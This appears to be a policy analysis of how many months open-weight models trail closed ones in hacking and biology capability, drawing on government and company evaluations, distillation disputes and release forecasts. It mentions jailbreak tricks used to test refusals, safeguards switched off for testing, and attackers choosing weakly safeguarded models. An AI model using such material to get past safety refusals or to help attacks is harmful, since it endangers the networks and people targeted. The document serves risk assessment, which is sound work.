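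UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched a month after GLM-5.2, on the same range. Over ten attempts it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps once. The two agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The range is easier than a real network because it has no defenders, doesn't penalize setting off alarms, and was built with a route to the goal.

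K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each milestone reached, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points between test runs means little.) But K3 did not achieve full code execution, the most damaging outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it on 20 on average. Full code execution lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The result was soon out of date. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

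The agencies did not convert K3's results into months. Their test was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what they could run. Two closed models had completed the range by the end of April 2026, about three months before K3's first complete run. By the time of that run, the two most reliable closed models were completing the range in six and seven attempts out of ten. The lag is therefore about three months if a single success counts as a match, but it is not yet known if K3 must be equally reliable. K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence about its true success rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

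Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found a similar gap between technical skill and the ability to complete a whole attack. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Atomic Tasks, a set of bounded technical problems. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks in several stages, while the three closed models did better. GLM-5.2 typically surveyed the network or completed an early break-in, then failed to carry the attack through.

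K3 solved at least one CyScenarioBench challenge, the first verified success by an open model that Irregular had tested. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and that closed models began to do so in early 2026. That suggests open models lagged by roughly four to six months for a first success. Neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 solved anything in FrontierCyber. Irregular gives no success rates for either model, so it is hard to tell how close they came.

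Some new models still struggled with long scenarios in November. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam was tested on 40 of Irregular's Atomic challenges and ten from CyScenarioBench, and it failed to solve most of the ten. Its developer rated it about level with comparable open models and thought the length and complexity of the scenarios were a more likely cause of the failures than its own test software.

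### Why long attacks lag further behind

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose that one model completes each step with 98% probability and another with 94%, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attack. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of completing all 32 steps is:

0.98^32 = 52% for the first model

0.94^32 = 14% for the second

The models look nearly equal on a single step, and a 70-task test could easily miss the difference. Over the whole attack, the first model succeeds almost four times as often. An open model can therefore seem to have caught up on narrow tasks while slightly lower reliability still keeps it months behind on a cyber range.

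In a real attack, a model can notice a failed step and try something else. Irregular found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 largely because it kept track of what it had already achieved, interpreted the output of its tools correctly and recovered from dead ends. Irregular concludes that the remaining gap between open and closed models has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with the ability to work reliably for a long time.

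AISI is less sure. A model that stalls at step 11 may be losing track of a long plan, or it may be unable to do that step. I think either could explain GLM-5.2's result. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for ten steps and then stopped, as it would if it hit a single hard obstacle, but a plan that had grown too long to manage could also have stopped it. The cause matters for the forecast because somebody could remove a single obstacle with a few training examples or a hint in the prompt, whereas fixing poor long-term planning would probably require a better model.

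Closed models went through the same stage. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the closed GPT-5.2-Codex did well on single skills but completed none of the CyScenarioBench challenges. GLM-5.2 later showed the same pattern. Weakness in long attacks is therefore not a permanent feature of open models. Clark suspects that open and closed models still differ in kind, because open models can look strong on the surface while lacking some of the best closed models' ability to generalise. He sees signs that K3 was tuned towards popular benchmarks. A long attack involves more unfamiliar situations than a short puzzle, so a model that generalises poorly would fall behind on long attacks first.

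The size of the difference is uncertain. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The extra two to three months for GLM-5.2 amount to one step in Anthropic's Opus series, from Opus 4.6 back to Opus 4.5. Closed models are released months apart, so this method cannot detect smaller differences.

### When tests understate an open model

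Testers may elicit less of an unfamiliar open model's ability than that of a closed model they have used for years. AISI acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, since it made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that suit them. If GLM-5.2 is more capable than its score indicates, the lag is shorter than four to seven months and defenders have less time.

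The token budget used in testing can greatly affect the measured lag. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a larger budget. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling, which is more than the whole lag between GLM-5 and the closed frontier. Giving every model the same budget doesn't fully make the comparison fair, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same work and run out sooner.

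AISI checked whether a tight token budget could explain the lag on its narrow tasks. It ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed models as before, so the budget can't explain the lag on single skills. The check doesn't cover the ranges, where a model has to spend tokens over a much longer attack, and it doesn't show how the models would have done with better tools.

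Tools can matter as much as the model. In a set of 59 hacking puzzles run by the company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28, the best result for an open model and level with some closed set-ups. Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tools, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, so the two scores reflect differences in tools as well as models.

The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models built through distillation (training on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one) match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

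Testing models one at a time may also miss what they can do together. In ten simulated break-ins, V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 tended to succeed on different targets. When Lebovic combined their results in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, the pair matched Opus 4.7. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, and ten scenarios are too few to establish that two open models equal one closed model. Still, an attacker can easily run two models, and a lag calculated from the best single model doesn't account for that.

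*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a system succeeded nine times out of nine with expert help and zero times out of nine on its own. The paper acknowledges that this help took months of design work and specialist knowledge that an ordinary attacker lacks. So the tools and help a model gets in testing should depend on the attacker a defender has in mind. A test with simple tools is a fair guide to what a novice could do soon after release, and a test with the best available tools is a better guide to what a well-funded group could do.

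Better elicitation would raise closed models' scores too, so it shortens the lag only if it raises open models' scores more. That is plausible at release, when few people have worked with the new model. It becomes more plausible later, because anyone can keep improving the tools used with published weights or train the weights further. For the same reason, a score from release week is a lower bound on what the model will eventually be able to do.

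### What an attacker can get

The joint test of K3 compares the models' full abilities, which may differ from what the public can get them to do. The agencies switched off the American models' external safeguards for the test, but the versions sold to the public have them on. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An attacker might therefore prefer K3 to a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

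A refusal rate can be a poor guide to what a model will help with. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

Refusals by closed models can also drive defenders towards open ones. Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it used its own copy of GLM-5.2, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The paper cautions that only matched trials could show how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

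Open models are also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. A full 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

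Low prices partly make up for low reliability. If K3 completes the range in one attempt out of ten, seven independent attempts give it slightly better than even odds of at least one success. On a real network, each failure might alert the defenders, so repeated attempts work best against organisations that don't monitor their networks. They don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, so V4-Pro's price of $1.19 is less alarming than it looks.

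For skilled attackers, the relevant lag is the one on single skills, because they can do the planning themselves. Lawfare points out that experts already use open models to find flaws and work faster, though nobody can simply ask an open model to conduct a whole campaign. The longer lag on whole attacks applies to people who need the model to do the planning.

### Biology

There is far less evidence on biological weapons, and much of it concerns whether a model answers dangerous questions, which is easier to measure than whether its answers would help. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail. Published tricks for getting past its refusals often made the answers less detailed.

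CAISI says this test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, confident and wrong answer would count against a model's safeguards while being useless to an attacker. The American models also had their external safeguards switched on, so they may be just as capable even if their answers revealed less. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.2 is less protected, but they don't show how many months its biological ability trails that of closed models.

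General science exams come closer to measuring knowledge. On GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Opus 4.8, 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. All four scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for differences to show. FrontierScience, a set of science-olympiad questions, is harder, and GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on it while the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%. CAISI does not report biology separately for either exam, and neither exam tests whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

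The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. The comparison suggests that the biological lag is also a matter of months, but it is a single finding about one model. The evidence on the cyber lag is broader, with several teams, hundreds of tasks and repeated measurements since 2025.

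Some broad assessments leave out biology. In February, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory updated their analysis of the risks of frontier models with tests of cyberattack, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but none of biology or chemistry.

To measure the lag in biological capabilities properly, researchers would have to give open and closed models the same tasks with the safeguards off and have specialists mark the answers for accuracy. That would test only knowledge. To measure how much a model helps novices, they would have to compare novices working with and without it on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and such a trial could easily take as long as the lag itself.

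Without those measurements, the general lag can only serve as a rough estimate, which could be too long or too short. Much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can train on, and open models already score close to closed ones on science exams, which suggests a short lag. But a program can't check whether a laboratory procedure would work, as it can immediately with an exploit, so developers have fewer cheap ways to train a model for practical biology. Those with more money and better access to experts could therefore stay ahead for longer. A specialised biological tool as cheap to train as AlphaFold might also appear without any closed model preceding it.

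## Why open models catch up, and what could break the pattern

Past lags between closed and open models are a guide to future ones only if their causes persist. It isn't obvious why open models stay within months of closed ones, since most developers of open models have far less computing power (compute). In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

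Epoch AI judges each possible explanation by whether it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a developer with ten times as much compute as another keeps the same advantage. This is the right test of whether open developers can match closed ones. Staying a few months behind is easier, because they can reach today's frontier later, when doing so costs less.

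### The falling cost of a given capability

The standard estimate, from data up to 2023, is that the compute needed for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, falls about threefold a year for a given level of capability. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues that it now falls much faster for developers who are catching up. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the author measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author expects a roughly 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

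A rate like this implies a lag. Suppose a follower has k times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold every year. The follower can afford the leader's present capability after t years, where r^t = k, so:

t = ln k / ln r

With a tenfold compute gap (k = 10), the results are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Time until the follower can afford it |
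|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Measured lags are mostly shorter than these. One reason may be that followers' budgets grow too. If a follower triples its compute every year, a 20-fold fall brings the capability within reach in under seven months instead of nine.

The rate is very uncertain. A critic in the comments objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used huge amounts of compute inefficiently, so other models could easily match them with less. The author dropped both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. But the rates for individual scores still ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low and predicted a fall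 of about 13-fold for one score over a year.

The falling cost is the combined effect of the other causes (better methods, copied ideas, distillation and post-training), so the cost would fall more slowly if they slowed down.

### Shared research and the knowledge that something works

Methods spread through papers, gossip, staff who change jobs, and researchers who reconstruct a rival's work from public hints. Open developers also share their own methods. Moonshot published K3's technical report and training infrastructure along with the weights, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), so its competitors can build on both the report and the infrastructure.

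Epoch AI doubts that the spread of know-how makes up for a tenfold compute gap, because know-how also reaches the richest developers, who read the same papers and can pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a developer that learned a rival's entire recipe on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't simply be following finished recipes. Closed developers could slow the spread further by publishing less and keeping their staff.

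Just knowing that something can be done sometimes helps others do it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke that barrier after Roger Bannister did. When the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2 appeared, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their system scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. After OpenAI's o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute.

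Neither case isolates the effect, since the followers had some technical hints and may already have been working on the problem. If the effect is large, though, public warnings are a problem, because announcing that a closed model has a dangerous capability alerts rivals that it is within reach as well as giving defenders notice to prepare.

### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The original form of the technique also used the probabilities the stronger model gave to every possible next word. Customers of closed models can't see those, so they train on the text alone. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer.

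How much a student model learns depends heavily on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the small open model Llama-3.2-3B solved 3% of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. On a harder maths test, the same change raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

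The most detailed accusation came in February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three targeted Claude's strengths in coding, tool use and multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

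The White House went further in July, when its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale but presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

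Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 launched. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his reply along with outside experts who called the accusation political. Xian counted from 1 July, but Cloutier and colleagues date Fable 5's release to early June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train one of the largest open models. The timing doesn't rule out the use of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot was querying on a large scale before February.

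Some people defend the practice itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and Meta has struggled to keep up with closed rivals whose outputs it could learn from.

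Nobody has a good estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag, only estimates of how much data changed hands. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He considers this enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Post-training for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used a 20-billion-token dataset. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But the amount of data is a crude measure of distillation's effect, because training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

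Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of its explanations for how developers with little compute keep up. It tentatively concludes from several indirect comparisons that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. The savings are larger for narrow skills but shrink if the student is much smaller than the teacher. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 71.5% on GPQA, into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

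The opposing view is that distillation gives a model little more than a start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Another model's outputs can't replace those attempts. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason this way without any borrowed examples, though less efficiently. If American developers cut off access to their models, Chinese developers could pay human experts to write examples, as American developers already do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects a cutoff to set Chinese developers back temporarily, with the worst effects on independent companies that lack the data Xiaomi or ByteDance has.

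Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time, for the same reason. In *How distillation is used today*, posted as natolambert, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3 or GLM-5.2. I find the case for a temporary setback fairly persuasive, but it rests on how training works, not on a measurement. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the borrowed data, and the accused developers have little reason to publish that comparison.

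A closed model's safeguards could slow the distillation of dangerous capabilities. K3 does well on general tests, but it scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a dataset of Claude's outputs would contain few of them. This explanation fits K3's scores, but nobody has tested it. Exploit-building may simply take longer to learn.

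### Post-training and tools

Developers can improve an existing base model through reinforcement learning on more tasks, which costs much less than training a new one. DeepSeek, for example, released an improved R1 only four months after the original, and Z.ai built GLM-5.3 through post-training alone.

These gains from reinforcement learning depend on having many varied tasks and a reliable way to check the answers, which is easier in coding and exploit development than in laboratory biology. They may also come to require more compute. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, so if closed developers keep generating more of them, the compute gap will matter more at this stage too.

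What a model can do also depends on its harness, the program that runs it, gives it tools, keeps track of its work and feeds results back to it. Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic's better harness for making Opus 4.5 more useful in practice than the higher-scoring GPT-5.2. Outsiders can write harnesses for open models too, so this advantage is fairly easy to copy. It would last longer if a developer kept its harness secret and trained the model specifically to use it.

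### What would lengthen the lag

Open developers would find it harder to match a capability that appears only in much larger models. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* gave rough guesses of three to five trillion parameters for the leading closed models and about twice that for Mythos Preview, compared with about one trillion for the largest open models. Since then, open models have reached 2.4 trillion parameters with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 2.8 trillion with K3.

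A shortage of chips could hold open developers back more than model size. If the compute gap grew from tenfold to a hundredfold, the lag would rise from nine months to 18, according to the formula above and assuming the compute needed falls 20-fold each year. Epoch AI thinks the gap may widen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls restrict China's supply of chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, smuggle them or eventually buy better domestic ones. Closed developers could also extend their lead by using their best models to speed up their own research.

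Hiding reasoning traces would make distillation harder, but there are ways around it. OpenAI never showed o1's full traces, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from full traces, but still a useful amount. Selling a model only to selected customers would be more effective because there would be fewer outputs to collect, but it would not stop the other reasons open models catch up.

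An open developer could also keep a dangerous capability out of the model it releases, for example by filtering the training data. This would lengthen the lag only if every open developer close to the frontier did the same, because the lag ends when any one of them releases a model with the capability.

### What would shorten it, or make it negative

An open developer that aims at one skill can catch up in it long before it catches up overall. Lambert suspects that most of Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from being extremely good at coding, which developers can train models to do using public code, so he expects open models to stay fairly close to the frontier there. If an open developer worked on a skill that closed developers had neglected or deliberately left out, an open model could have it first. The release lag would then be negative, and there would be no early warning from closed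 models.

The lag can also shrink because closed developers wait to release models they have finished training. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They estimate that Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos's training ended, assuming it ended in mid-February.

Defenders don't necessarily lose time when a developer delays announcing a capability. Suppose that in the invented example from the start, the public learns of the capability on 1 May instead of 1 March. The internal lead I grows from two months to four and the release lag L shrinks from five to three, so their sum is still seven. If the developer says nothing until 1 September, a month after the open model arrives, L is minus one month, and I + L is still seven. The effect on defenders depends on whether they hear about the capability during the silence. A long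 silence might even give them extra time, because rivals would have no outputs to distil and no proof that the capability was possible.

### If the strongest open developers stop releasing weights

The discussion so far concerns whether an open developer can match a closed model. A developer that does may still decide not to release the weights. The forecast would then fail, and no measurement of capability would have predicted it.

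Meta shows how quickly such decisions change. Zuckerberg argued for open release in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a computer with one graphics card, and planned to release more, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). But when version 1.3 of its more powerful Muse Spark came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

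Alibaba has moved the other way. It had kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while opening most of the others, but in August 2026 it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, a week after launch, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026).

Moonshot published the weights of K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November, and it has a commercial reason to continue. Three days after launching K3, it had to stop accepting subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's capacity allows.

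Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety tests, and DeepSeek has now made a similar step formal. Under a policy of 3 December, a model that DeepSeek approves for its online service needs separate approval before anyone can download it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. The policy reaffirms DeepSeek's commitment to open weights but also gives the company a procedure for withholding them.

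The Chinese government could restrict releases from several developers at once. In July it discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same month, President Xi Jinping called in one speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

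In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. An account linked to state television said the controls concern transferring the technology itself, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models online. Days later, the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So Chinese developers can still get permission, but the government is building a system that could allow it to refuse.

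A single government order could make every Chinese developer withhold its next model, so a sudden stop is more likely than it would be if each company decided alone. If five developers each had an even chance of withholding their next model and chose independently, all five would withhold only about 3% of the time. After such an order, the lag between closed and open models would depend on developers elsewhere. It would probably grow at first by about three months, the gap between the best American and Chinese open models in late 2026. It could grow further if American developers had relied on Chinese open models for methods and data.

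A defender should therefore forecast both when an open developer will be able to match a capability and how likely that developer is to publish the weights.

### When people can afford to run the weights

Most people can't run an open model with a given level of ability until months after the first one is released. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The text, as copied on the Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. That autumn, Epoch AI estimated that open models of any size lagged the frontier by 3.5 months. Users with a good gaming computer therefore got a given level of ability roughly three to eight months after the first open release. The real wait may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

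The largest models need far more hardware. In April 2026, Lambert estimated that serving a model with eight trillion parameters, his guess at the size of something like Mythos Preview, would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He warned against treating these figures as ground truth, but the chip count matches the memory needed. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up eight terabytes, which just fits on 100 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. By the same arithmetic, K3 would need about 35 chips and cost about $3,500 a day, which a criminal gang or a government could afford but most individuals could not.

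They can use a hosting company instead of running a private copy. The company can spread the cost of the chips over thousands of customers and charge each one only for the tokens used, which is why AISI could price a full simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 at $46. The hosting market is already large. One company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

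A company that hosts an open model can refuse requests and ban customers, much as a closed developer can. Someone who wants to use a very large open model without being watched still has to pay for the chips or steal access to them. For an attacker with little money, the date that matters may be when an equally capable model can run on a gaming computer.

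## A test of the forecast: Claude Mythos Preview and the open models that followed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that its hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. People soon began predicting how long open models would take to match it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after the announcement. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's best model on one hacking benchmark and far behind it on another. Whether the forecasts came true therefore depends on what counts as a match.

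### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then build an exploit for it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be secure. Five million automated tests had missed another, in the video software FFmpeg. Several flaws in the core of Linux would have let an attacker take over the whole machine.

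The model's hacking abilities came from general improvements, not from any training by Anthropic specifically to hack. Every other leading developer was pursuing the same improvements, which was a good reason to expect their models to gain similar abilities.

UK AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier models. It solved 68.6% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 soon did slightly better than Mythos Preview.

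Mythos Preview stood out more in long attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public results. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on Cooling Tower, the second of AISI's cyber ranges, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, it finished 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also has a test built from 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every program that Anthropic tried it on, given up to eight attempts at each.

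### The dispute over how large the advance was

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that no disaster followed when OpenAI launched it.

In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. Mythos Preview was probably the bigger jump, though the intervals overlap.

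The sceptics' comparison had two weaknesses. Some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a much stronger version in April. Many of the tests were also so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests of exploit-building showed a clear difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models, so it looked at how many flaws companies reported. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws in April was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running it.

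There are signs that older models could already find software flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

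This affects how to score the forecasts. If Mythos Preview was only slightly better than earlier models at finding flaws, open models had little to catch up on, and it was fairly safe to predict that they would soon match it. Parity in exploit-building was much harder to predict.

The target for open models also changed. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A forecast of when open models would match "Mythos" could therefore refer to either Mythos model, and a forecast about the closed frontier could soon refer to a different model altogether.

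### What people predicted

Anthropic itself gave no date, writing only that it would "not be long" before the capabilities spread. Others were more specific:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Stamos, 7 April | Open models catch up in finding bugs in "something like six months" | Around 7 October 2026 |
| Nathan Lambert, April | The usual delay is 6 to 18 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2027, if counted from the announcement |
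| Tang Jie, June | An open rival to Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year | By 31 December 2026 |
| Jason Clinton, June | 7 to 10 months | 7 November 2026 to 7 February 2027, if counted from the announcement |

Stamos is chief product officer at the security firm Corridor and used to run security at Facebook. He gave Platformer his estimate on the day of the announcement. It compared how well open models and the leading closed models in general find bugs, not Mythos Preview specifically. He added that every ransomware gang would then be able to find flaws and turn them into weapons, at minimal cost and without leaving traces for the police. That claim is much stronger than parity on a benchmark, and test scores can't confirm it.

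Lambert's range, in Interconnects, described the usual delay for capabilities in general. He was unsure whether open models were keeping to a lag of six to nine months in hacking, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos Preview or what tools it relied on. He expected open models to fall further behind overall, though not in coding.

Lambert also measured the delay from an earlier point than most. He counted from when a capability exists inside a closed lab until someone reproduces it in the open, so his delay includes the internal lead I as well as the release lag L. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that Mythos finished training in mid-February. If we count from then, Lambert's range runs from mid-August 2026 to mid-August 2027.

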